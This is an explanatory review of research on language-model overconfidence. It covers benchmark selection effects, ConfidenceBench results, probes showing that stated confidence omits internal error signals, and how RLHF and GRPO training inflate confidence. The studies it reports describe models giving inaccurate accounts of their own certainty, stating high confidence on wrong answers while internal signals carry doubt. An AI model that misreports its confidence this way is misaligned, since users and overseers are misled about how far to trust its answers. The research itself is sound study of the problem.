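By autumn 2026, the most accurate model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard scored 54.8% with a calibration error of 39. That error is less than half of o1's, but it implies a mean confidence of about 94%, which is no lower than o1's. The next two models had nearly equal accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51, which imply mean confidences of about 67% and 97%. Low accuracy on these questions therefore doesn't always come with high confidence.

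A low calibration error also doesn't prove that a model is more confident when it is right. In August 2025, o3 had the lowest error on the same leaderboard, at 34. Han and colleagues replaced o3's confidence scores with random numbers between 0 and 100 and got an error of 36. They also found no clear relationship between o3's confidence and its accuracy. Much of its improvement over o1 came from stating lower confidence on average.

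### Selecting questions that models fail

Contributors could submit a question only if leading models failed it. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 all had to get a short-answer question wrong. If the question had no image, two other OpenAI models also had to get it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, one model could be right, to allow for lucky guesses. About 13,000 questions passed, out of more than 70,000 attempts.

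This kind of selection can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. On a test made from the 200 it got wrong, it would have 80% confidence and 0% accuracy if the same answers were reused. If it answered the questions again, it would get some right, depending on how many of the failures were bad luck. The four main screening models scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished exam, so most of the failures persisted.

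The objection is strongest for those four models, whose results made up most of the early figures. Kimi K2.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were not used in the screening and still had errors of 46 to 67. Selection probably affects their results too, though less directly, since a question that misleads one model will often mislead another.

Results on easy questions help to separate the effect of selection from a model's failure to lower its confidence on hard questions. Han and colleagues tested the same OpenAI models on GSM8k, a set of simple mathematics problems. o1's accuracy rose from 8% on Humanity's Last Exam to 96% on GSM8k, while its confidence rose only from 93% to 100%. Selection explains o1's low accuracy on the harder test, but not why its confidence was nearly as high on specialist research questions as on simple word problems. o3's confidence rose more, from 55%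 to 84%, but its accuracy on GSM8k was 97%, so it was underconfident there by 13 points.

The gaps on Humanity's Last Exam are therefore poor estimates of how overconfident a model is in ordinary use. Comparisons between later models of similar accuracy, such as the two with errors of 20 and 51, are more informative because both models answered the same selected questions.

### Wrong answer keys

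Screening also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 30 of them with wrong keys, and the screening models solve 800 of the other 970. The remaining 200 include all 30 questions with wrong keys, so the error rate rises from 3% to 15%.

Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with the answer key on 15.4% of the public questions, and on about 18% in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in July 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The estimates differ partly because Phan and colleagues had several experts review each question. Their 18% would have been 25% if one expert's disagreement had been enough to flag a question.

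Even if every disputed case were a right answer marked wrong, errors in the answer key on 15.4% of questions could add at most 15.4 points to the overconfidence gap.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, measured how correcting the benchmark's questions changes calibration error. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. They tested models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections, with five runs per question. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45 to 36, Claude Opus 4.6's from 40 to 32 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 56 to 49. Across the seven models in their results table, the corrections reduced calibration error by between an eighth and a fifth.

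The effect was much larger on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, where GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28. Many of the confident answers that had been scored as wrong were correct.

These improvements may be somewhat overstated. Zhai and colleagues used leading models to help find faulty questions and suggest repairs, although human experts made the final decisions. That process is more likely to catch an answer key that marks models' correct answers wrong than one that matches their mistakes. On the other hand, the uncertain questions may still contain uncorrected errors.

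The corrections also showed that the models were almost as confident on badly posed questions as on the repaired versions. When Zhai and colleagues fixed problem statements that were ambiguous or lacked necessary information, average confidence rose by only 2 to 11 points, depending on the model.

The exam's organisers now maintain a revised version called HLE-Rolling. Their September 2026 update replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a private set, so a model's calibration error could rise between versions even if its behaviour stayed the same.

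### ConfidenceBench

Matthew ffrench-Constant wrote the 200 questions of ConfidenceBench by hand, without screening them against models. They are multiple-choice with four options, and they remain private so that models cannot train on them. Four categories have 50 questions each: spatial reasoning, precise calculation, recall of particular words from well-known books, and facts that a model has no way of knowing. One question in the last category is about the colour of a kiosk on a certain Madrid street corner on a certain day.

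ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran 15 models three times on every question. They counted a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, since dropping refusals would have favoured models that decline hard questions. Guessing at random and stating 25% every time gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

| Model | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
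| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| *Human volunteer* | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.121 | 75.8% | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 72.1% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.083 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.078 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.141 |
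| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6% | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

The bottom five models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence, even though each answered more than half the questions correctly. Their confident mistakes hurt their scores more than their correct answers helped. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last despite being newer than most of the others.

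The order near the top is less certain because, with only 200 questions, an ECE below 0.10 is hard to distinguish from perfect calibration, and eight of the 15 models are in that range. The human result comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, so it shows that the best models are competitive with one careful person but not how they compare with people in general. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models* describes a broader comparison that Don Moore, a co-author of the LifeEval study, has set up. People and models guess how others answered a survey, then estimate their own and others' performance.

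The two best models on ConfidenceBench are poorly calibrated on Humanity's Last Exam. Claude Opus 4.6 has a calibration error of 46 on the exam but is slightly underconfident in all four ConfidenceBench categories. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has an error of 50 on the exam and an ECE of 0.086 on ConfidenceBench. The exam uses RMS error, which is never lower than ECE, but a difference this large must come mainly from the questions. Any claim that a model is overconfident therefore needs to name the test.

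### Effort and number of attempts

Comparisons between models should also hold reasoning effort constant. On ConfidenceBench, changing only GPT-5's effort setting moved it between third and seventh place among the 15 models. Phan and colleagues found that accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam rose with response length up to about 16,000 tokens and then fell. A model's calibration error could therefore change with its effort setting even if its stated confidence stayed the same.

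Claude Opus 4.6 has an error of 46 on Scale AI's leaderboard but 40 in the tests by Zhai and colleagues before any corrections. The leaderboard includes questions with images and sets the temperature to 0 where possible, while Zhai and colleagues used text-only questions, each model's recommended settings and five runs. The six-point gap is larger than the gaps between several models in the February 2026 results.

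Whether a model is overconfident also depends on how many attempts its confidence covers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested models on questions that are easy for people, grouped into families of four similar prompts. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. They succeeded at least once in every family, but succeeded every time in only 85.8% of families on average. A model that stated 97% confidence would be well calibrated for one attempt, three points underconfident about succeeding at least once and 11 points overconfident about succeeding every time.

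## What a model says and what its internal signals show

A model that is confidently wrong may have no information that its answer is wrong, or it may have that information and fail to report it. If it has the information, better reporting could fix the overconfidence. Otherwise, the model needs more knowledge or an outside check. The evidence suggests that both happen, for different kinds of error.

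### Faithful and calibrated confidence

Two hypothetical models each attempt the earlier factor problem ten times, get it wrong every time and always state 95% confidence. Model A answers 353 on every run, so its agreement is 1. Model B gives nine different answers, one of them twice, so its agreement is 0.2. Both have an overconfidence gap of 95 points.

Stated confidence is faithful if it matches the model's internal confidence, and calibrated if it matches accuracy. If we use agreement to measure internal confidence, Model A is faithful but miscalibrated, and Model B is neither faithful nor calibrated. If both models stated their agreement exactly, Model A would state 100% and its gap would grow to 100 points, while Model B would state 20% and its gap would shrink to 20. Agreement is only one internal signal, and a probe of Model A's activations might still mark 353 as doubtful.

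*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives a standard formula for the faithfulness of a response with L sentences:

F = 1 − (1/L) · Σ_l |dec(s_l) − conf(s_l)|

Here dec is the degree of certainty that sentence s_l conveys to a reader, and conf is the model's internal confidence in that sentence. If we treat each answer as one sentence, Model A scores 0.95 and Model B scores 0.25.

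Researchers usually average this score evenly across levels of internal confidence, from 0 to 1, so a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. In *MetaFaith* (2025), every model scored close to 0.5 or lower when the prompt did not ask it to express uncertainty. A higher score doesn't prove that a model reports its confidence well, because a model that always sounded 50% sure would score 0.75.

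### Early evidence: P(True) and P(IK)

Early evidence that models have information about their own errors came from Kadavath and colleagues, who tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters in 2022. P(True), the probability a model assigns to one of its own answers being true, distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It worked better in larger models and when the prompt included several of the model's other answers to the same question.

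Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict P(IK), the probability that the model can answer a given question. They labelled the training questions according to the model's success at answering them. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) still helped to separate the arithmetic and programming questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but it was poorly calibrated in those two subjects. P(IK) rose when the prompt included a relevant source document or a correct hint.

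A high P(IK) might show only that a question is easy for everyone. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so P(IK) reflects some self-knowledge as well as general difficulty.

Neither method asks the model to state a confidence in words, so these results did not show whether models would report the information in their internal signals. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) argued that they often don't. It trained classifiers on activations and found more information about the truth of answers than earlier work had recognised.

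### The Gemma 3 4B study

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) measured the difference between stated and internal confidence in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The model answered 1,000 trivia questions and gave its confidence in each answer as a percentage. It got 57.2% of the questions right, but 97.7% of its confidence figures were at or near the maximum.

| Signal | AUROC |
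|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.554 |
| Entropy of the first token | 0.701 |
| Probe, last layer | 0.805 |
| Stated confidence after fine-tuning | 0.774 |

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and it is zero when one token has all the probability. Cacioli also tried probes at five other positions in the network, with AUROCs from 0.619 to 0.837.

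The probe had an advantage over stated confidence because Cacioli fitted it to 2,000 other questions marked right or wrong. Entropy requires no such labels, and it still ranked the answers much better than stated confidence did. This is good evidence that the model's stated confidence leaves out information present in its internal signals.

Cacioli then used the same 2,000 questions to train the model to state better confidence figures. The model answered each question ten times, and its target confidence ranged from 5% if no answer was right to 95% if all ten were. The preregistered version of the training left out the 893 questions whose most common answer was wrong. Nearly all the remaining targets were high, and AUROC fell to 0.509. When Cacioli included those questions, AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.501.

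The retrained model gave 5% confidence on about half the test questions and was right on 22.3% of those. It gave 95% on nearly all the rest and was right on 77.1%. Its overall accuracy fell by 7.5 points, so the training changed its answers as well as the confidence it reported. The successful version was not preregistered, and the study covers one model and one training seed.

The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for what it calls self-consistency over ten samples. This measure counts how many samples are correct, so it requires the answer key, unlike agreement among the samples, which a user could observe.

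A model's stated confidence can rank its answers well and still be too high. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied an eight-billion-parameter forecasting model and found an AUROC of about 0.76 for both its stated confidence and a probe of its internal signals. But forecasts given 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and expected calibration error was 0.093 for stated confidence, compared with 0.044 for the probe. For this model, correcting the stated numbers would be enough, because they already ranked answers as well as the probe did.

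### When the confidence signal forms

A model might make up a confidence figure only when a prompt asks for one. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested this on Gemma 3 27B, a larger model in the same family. Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. A language model processes tokens in order, so its activations at the line break cannot depend on the later request.

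Kumaran and colleagues took the line-break activations from a question where the model stated low confidence and inserted them into one where it stated high confidence, which lowered the stated confidence. The reverse swap raised it, while swaps at the next token had no such effect. The model had therefore formed a confidence signal before it reached the request to state its confidence.

That signal is more than a summary of token probabilities. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures of token probability together explained 10%. But stated confidence was slightly worse than average token probability at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

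The difference between stated confidence and token-level signals is much smaller here than in Gemma 3 4B. Model size may be one reason, but the prompts also differed. Kumaran and colleagues used named confidence classes in their main tests, while Cacioli asked for a percentage. Prompt wording probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the 27B model still had an AUROC of 0.68 when a short prompt asked it for a number from 0 to 9.

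### Components that inflate stated confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They studied Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have three billion parameters each. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one, left the rest of the prompt unchanged and measured the change in the model's preference for high over low ratings.

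They then selected the cases where inserting the truth sharply lowered confidence, and traced the change to particular components. Most of the important components were in the middle and later layers, and largely the same ones appeared across three sets of questions. The top 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections in each model carried most of the effect. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings.

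Zhao and colleagues also adjusted the ten most important components while the model was rating its answers. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the best adjustment cut ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.018 for Llama. In a check on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, ECE fell from 0.647 to 0.068. The gains were smaller on MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

Lower calibration error doesn't show that the models became better at recognising their mistakes, and the study doesn't report AUROC, which would measure this. Qwen's mean stated confidence on PopQA was about 66%, so an ECE of 0.492 implies that it was right about 17% of the time if it was overconfident throughout. A model that stated 17% for every answer would have a Brier score of 0.141. Qwen's best score after the adjustment was 0.130, down from 0.430, so most of the improvement came from lower confidence overall. Platt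 scaling, which corrects the stated confidence without changing the model, gave a lower ECE than either adjustment in all four of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons.

A control experiment suggests that these components respond to whether the answer is the model's own. The researchers replaced the model's wrong answers, such as "architect" for Henry Feilden's occupation, with the truth ("politician"), another plausible wrong answer ("priest") or something irrelevant ("board game"). On average, the preference for high ratings fell by 8.5 units with the truth, 7.7 with the other plausible answer and 8.7 with the irrelevant one.

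This evidence does not show that the components suppress information about an error. The cases were selected because the model rated its own wrong answer above the correct one, so they resemble Model A's errors. In other cases, inserting the correct answer raised confidence, which suggests that the model had some information that its own answer was worse. None of the top ten components for those cases were in the first set.

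### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, make a more direct case for a reporting failure. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen models of seven to eight billion parameters, they used one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state. Each probe defines a direction in activation space along which its prediction rises.

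In Qwen2.5-7B, the two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Moving along one direction therefore barely changes the other probe's prediction. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model encodes its chance of success but does not use it when stating its confidence.

Perpendicular directions are weak evidence of a special mechanism, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. As a check, Miao and Ungar compared groups of ten directions for each property. The average angle between the groups was 76° to 80°, compared with about 79° for random groups. The two signals are about as unrelated as chance would make them, which fits the absence of a link between them better than active suppression.

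The relationship changed when one prompt asked the model both to rate its confidence and to solve the problem. Using a different method to find the directions, Miao and Ungar measured a cosine similarity as high as +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating, and as low as −0.63 when it asked for both. They call this "reasoning contamination", but they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the effect must come from the combined instruction.

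They also used the accuracy probe to correct stated confidence. For each question, they shifted the model's activations until it stated roughly the confidence the probe indicated. On mathematics problems, this reduced ECE from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. Stated confidence can therefore be made to reflect the probe's information. But the probe was trained on correct answers, and the method averages 50 confidence ratings per question, which uses a large share of a small compute budget.

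### Wording in reasoning models

Gani and colleagues tested faithfulness in models that write long chains of reasoning. They had a judge model score how certain each step sounded and compared these scores with three internal measures based on activations, token probabilities and repeated sampling. For the sampling measure, they restarted the chain from just before a step, generated ten continuations and counted how many were consistent with the original step.

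One model they tested, an eight-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, was right 6.3% of the time on Humanity's Last Exam. Its wording had an average certainty of 0.68, and the three internal measures averaged between 0.65 and 0.73. On average, it sounded about as confident as it was internally, and both levels were far above its accuracy. This resembles Model A, though the internal measures describe individual steps and not the final answer.

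How certain a model sounds and its internal confidence can match on average but be only weakly related across individual chains. Gani and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the two across models and tasks. It was 0.63 when they used token probabilities to measure internal confidence, but only 0.10 when they used repeated sampling. Whether a model looks faithful therefore depends heavily on the internal measure.

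Training on reasoning examples made models' wording less certain but did not lower their internal confidence. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on two million reasoning chains, the certainty of its wording on graduate-level questions fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its confidence as measured from its activations rose from 0.84 to 0.89. Its faithfulness score fell from 0.82 to 0.53. Phrases such as "wait, let me check" are therefore poor evidence that a model has detected a problem. Prompting models to express their uncertainty faithfully made almost no difference to the scores.

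### Errors that training does not reveal

If models always have information about their errors, training should teach them to use it to predict their own accuracy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer tested this in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026) by training ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the models answered without writing any reasoning.

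The training worked well by the usual measure. On test questions, the correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.04 before training and 0.73 afterwards, although the first figure came from stated confidence and the second from a probe. Yax and colleagues then checked whether the trained confidence was tracking accuracy or consistency, which they define for a question with M options as

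consistency = 1 − H(p) / log M

where H(p) is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the options. Suppose a model gives 70% to one of four options and 10% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.32 whichever option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.7 if the favoured option is right and 0.1 if it is wrong.

On medical topics absent from the training set, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). The model was overconfident on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option, and its confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

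The subject matter alone doesn't explain this difference. When Yax and colleagues trained models on arithmetic and tested them on science or medicine, confidence again correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy. The correlation with accuracy was still substantial because a competent model's consistent answers are usually right, but this kind of confidence can't be used to identify answers that are consistently wrong.

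This is strong evidence that small models lack usable information about some of their errors. The training directly rewarded accurate predictions, so a tendency to understate uncertainty can't explain the failure. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can be as confident in a false belief as in a true one, and that its internal signals may look the same for both.

Their result also means that the earlier probe scores may not carry over to other kinds of questions. Cacioli's probe and Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe were trained on questions similar to their test questions, and Yax and colleagues found that confidence tracks accuracy best under that condition. When Cacioli's retrained model was tested on a different benchmark, MMLU, the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.774 to 0.616.

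### Two kinds of factual error

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) shows why some errors are easier to detect than others. A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it has learned a strong link between him and the city. The same link helps it answer correctly that Obama studied there. When asked about an obscure person, it may simply produce a plausible city.

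Cheang and colleagues separated these cases by blocking the model from using the subject's name when it produced the answer. If blocking the name changed the output more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed the error as associated with the subject. They then trained probes to tell each kind of error from correct answers.

| Model | Signal | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, other errors |
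|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | Last-token probe | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B | Last-token probe | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B | Token probability | 0.46 | 0.89 |

For other errors, the internal signals contain plenty of information that the model could report. For associated errors, token probability is useless and the probe is only moderately better than chance. Some of this difference follows from how associated errors are defined, as errors that rely on the subject as much as correct answers do. But Cheang and colleagues found that associated errors also resembled correct answers on measures they had not used to classify the answers, such as the size of the activations for the subject's name.

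Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's mistakes overall, but about 29% of its mistakes on the most popular subjects. The share of mistakes that better reporting could fix therefore depends on which subjects users ask about.

### Evidence from larger models

Most of these experiments tested models with three to nine billion parameters on short factual questions, and the results may not carry over to long mathematical reasoning. Outside researchers can't repeat the activation experiments on most commercial models, so studies of larger models have to rely mainly on their outputs.

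Larger models also make consistent errors. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) examined judgments by models including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that 60% of 2,014 errors occurred when consistency was high. Even so, the odds of an error were about eight times higher when consistency was low. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), every person who ran the test found GPT-4.1 confidently wrong on 28% of a set of difficult science questions. Shuffling the options often changed which answer the model favoured, so some of these errors came from a preference for certain answer letters.

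Larger models may still have information about their errors that agreement between samples doesn't reveal. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) asked a DeepSeek model and Claude Sonnet to rate the probability that their finished answers were true. The ratings distinguished true answers from false ones with AUROCs of 0.920 and 0.959. The share of three further samples that supported each answer did worse, at 0.765 and 0.790, partly because all three samples repeated the mistake for six of the 17 wrong answers. The exact figures are uncertain because one model made only nine errors and the other eight, but they suggest that asking a capable model to rate its answer can be more useful than using the same compute for a few more samples.

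## How training produces overconfidence, and whether different rewards remove it

Training can make a language model overconfident in at least three ways. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" encourage guessing, preference training favours confident-sounding answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) concentrates a model's probability on a few chains of reasoning. None of these fully explains why a model would state 95% confidence in a wrong answer. Rewarding accurate confidence has cut calibration error by between a sixth and two thirds on questions like those used in training, usually with a small loss of accuracy. The improvement is smaller on unfamiliar subjects, where much of it comes from the model lowering its confidence in every answer.

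### Grading that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and colleagues, argues that benchmark scoring encourages models to guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess has some chance of being right, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it doesn't know. Developers choose models and training methods partly by these scores.

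Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing an answer correctly. If wrong answers carry no penalty, a guess earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. If the test deducts k points for a wrong answer, the guess earns 0.2 − 0.8k on average. The break-even deduction is a quarter of a point, which the SAT, an American college entrance test, used for many years on questions with five options. In general, guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds k/(1 + k). With a deduction of three points, that chance must exceed 75%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating such a threshold in the instructions for each question.

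OpenAI published an example alongside the paper. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right, got 75% wrong and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. o4-mini is ahead by two percentage points on accuracy alone. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

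Some evidence suggests that training models to reason also makes them overconfident. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that this training made models 24% worse, on average, at declining questions they should not answer.

The argument's main weakness is that it explains why a model answers, but not why it overstates its confidence. An ordinary benchmark gives a guess the same score whether the model states 20% or 95% confidence, so it neither corrects nor rewards overconfidence. A penalty for errors also works only if the model can tell a question it has a 20% chance of answering correctly from one where the chance is 90%. Yax and colleagues found that small models often can't when their errors are consistent.

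### Preference training

Before RLVR became common, developers relied mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to score highly on the reward model. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers that sound confident, whether or not they are right, the language model will learn to sound confident.

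In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) attached confidence scores to answers and measured how reward models rated them. The reward models tended to give higher ratings to answers with high stated confidence, regardless of the answers' quality.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contains the best-known evidence of the effect on a finished model. On a subset of MMLU, the model's ECE was 0.007 after pretraining and 0.074 after the later stages of training. These figures come from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options, not from its stated confidence. Several things changed between the two versions, so the comparison can't show that human preferences caused the increase.

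The damage may also have been easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues found that dividing a preference-trained model's scores by a single temperature of 2.5 largely restored its calibration. Preference training had made the probabilities too extreme, but they still carried much of the same information. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that the confidence such models stated in words was often better calibrated than their token probabilities. Poor calibration in one of these signals therefore doesn't show that training harmed the other.

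### How RLVR concentrates probability

Many RLVR experiments use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each training question, the model writes a group of answers, often eight, and a checker gives each a reward r of 1 or 0. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The update makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. If one answer in eight is right, its advantage is +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. "I don't know" would also get −0.38, so the grading problem that Kalai and colleagues describe applies directly to this kind of training.

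The expected reward on a question equals the total probability of all correct chains, so a model can maximize it by putting all its probability on one correct chain or by spreading it over several. If two correct chains each have a probability of 0.5, the expected reward is already 1, and moving everything to one of them gains nothing. Ma and colleagues therefore claim too much in their proof that the best a model can do is put all its probability on one correct chain, a near-certainty they say carries over to new questions, including those the model gets wrong.

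The learning process is a more likely cause. An update raises the probability only of correct chains that the model happened to sample, which makes the model more likely to sample them again.

Experiments confirm this concentration. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The model's mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, while the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The confidence figures are too high to be the sequence probabilities that the paper defines, so they are probably averages per token. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* that a smaller Qwen model's confidence approached 1 for both right and wrong reasoning chains.

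Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether concentrating probability on fewer tokens contributes to overconfidence. They added a term to GRPO that rewards or penalizes entropy, the spread of the model's probability over possible tokens. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave higher average probabilities to the tokens of right answers than to those of wrong ones. Plain GRPO raised both averages and narrowed the difference. A small entropy penalty strengthened both effects, a bonus weakened them, and a larger bonus weakened them further. This graded response is good evidence that concentration contributes to overconfidence in token probabilities, although it comes from one model and does not cover stated confidence.

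Zhou and colleagues attribute the concentration to clipping, a rule that limits how far an update can change a token's probability, typically to 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 50% can therefore rise to 60%, but one with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, which holds back unlikely alternatives. This explains the concentration better than their own argument, which is that successful tokens keep rising until they reach the upper limit, while failed ones stop falling at the lower limit. Those limits are symmetric, so they don't explain a one-way drift by themselves. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28%, entropy stopped collapsing. Entropy still fell somewhat when they removed clipping altogether, so clipping is only part of the cause.

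In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) found that token probabilities became steadily worse at ranking different answers to the same question during GRPO training, even as accuracy improved. They prove that, to a first approximation, GRPO increases the total difference in average log-probability between right and wrong answers, so a large increase for one pair can offset another pair falling into the wrong order. The proof shows why GRPO needn't improve the ranking, but not why the ranking got worse. Concentration also affects how much a model gains from repeated attempts, as a later section discusses.

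### Whether RLVR increases stated overconfidence

Higher token probabilities don't necessarily mean a larger gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Ma and colleagues and three other teams have measured stated confidence in Qwen3-8B before and after plain RLVR, usually as a baseline for their own methods. The other teams' papers are *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026). The tables below label the paper by Wang, Luo and colleagues by its method, CalibSFT, because two of the teams have a first author named Wang.

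| Study | Test questions | Accuracy, before → after | ECE, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Mathematics | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 |
| Fan and colleagues | Mathematics | 43.9% → 70.6% | 0.472 → 0.199 |
| Fan and colleagues | Programming | 45.5% → 58.1% | 0.418 → 0.182 |
| Wang and colleagues, CalibSFT | Mathematics | 59.3% → 64.2% | 0.344 → 0.315 |
| Wang and colleagues, CalibSFT | Other subjects | 45.4% → 43.9% | 0.469 → 0.515 |
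| Lee and Lee | Mathematics | 55.6% → 66.6% | 0.42 → 0.32 |
| Lee and Lee | Other subjects | 51.4% → 47.2% | 0.34 → 0.48 |

Calibration error fell in every test on the kind of question used in training. Accuracy rose, while stated confidence was already so high it had little room to increase. In Fan and colleagues' mathematics tests, accuracy plus ECE implies a mean confidence of about 91% both before and after training. On other subjects, accuracy fell slightly and calibration error rose.

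The model's stated confidence was therefore already too high before RLVR. RLVR left the model very confident on familiar questions and made it more overconfident on unfamiliar ones. The starting model was the released Qwen3-8B, which had already been through several stages of training, so these experiments can't show which of those stages caused the original overconfidence.

Ma and colleagues reach a more negative conclusion partly because they emphasise another measure, positive calibration error, which counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. For token-based confidence, positive calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 while ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. As the paper defines it, this error can't exceed ECE on the same answers and bins, so the code must have computed something else.

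The evidence on discrimination is also mixed. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.609 to 0.532 after GRPO. In the mathematics tests by Fan and colleagues, it rose from 0.644 to 0.775, with large differences between training runs.

### How dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates forecasts

GRPO has a separate flaw that appears when the reward depends on a forecast. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of partly random events, such as the result of a biology experiment. The reward was based on the logarithmic score, so the best forecast should be the true probability.

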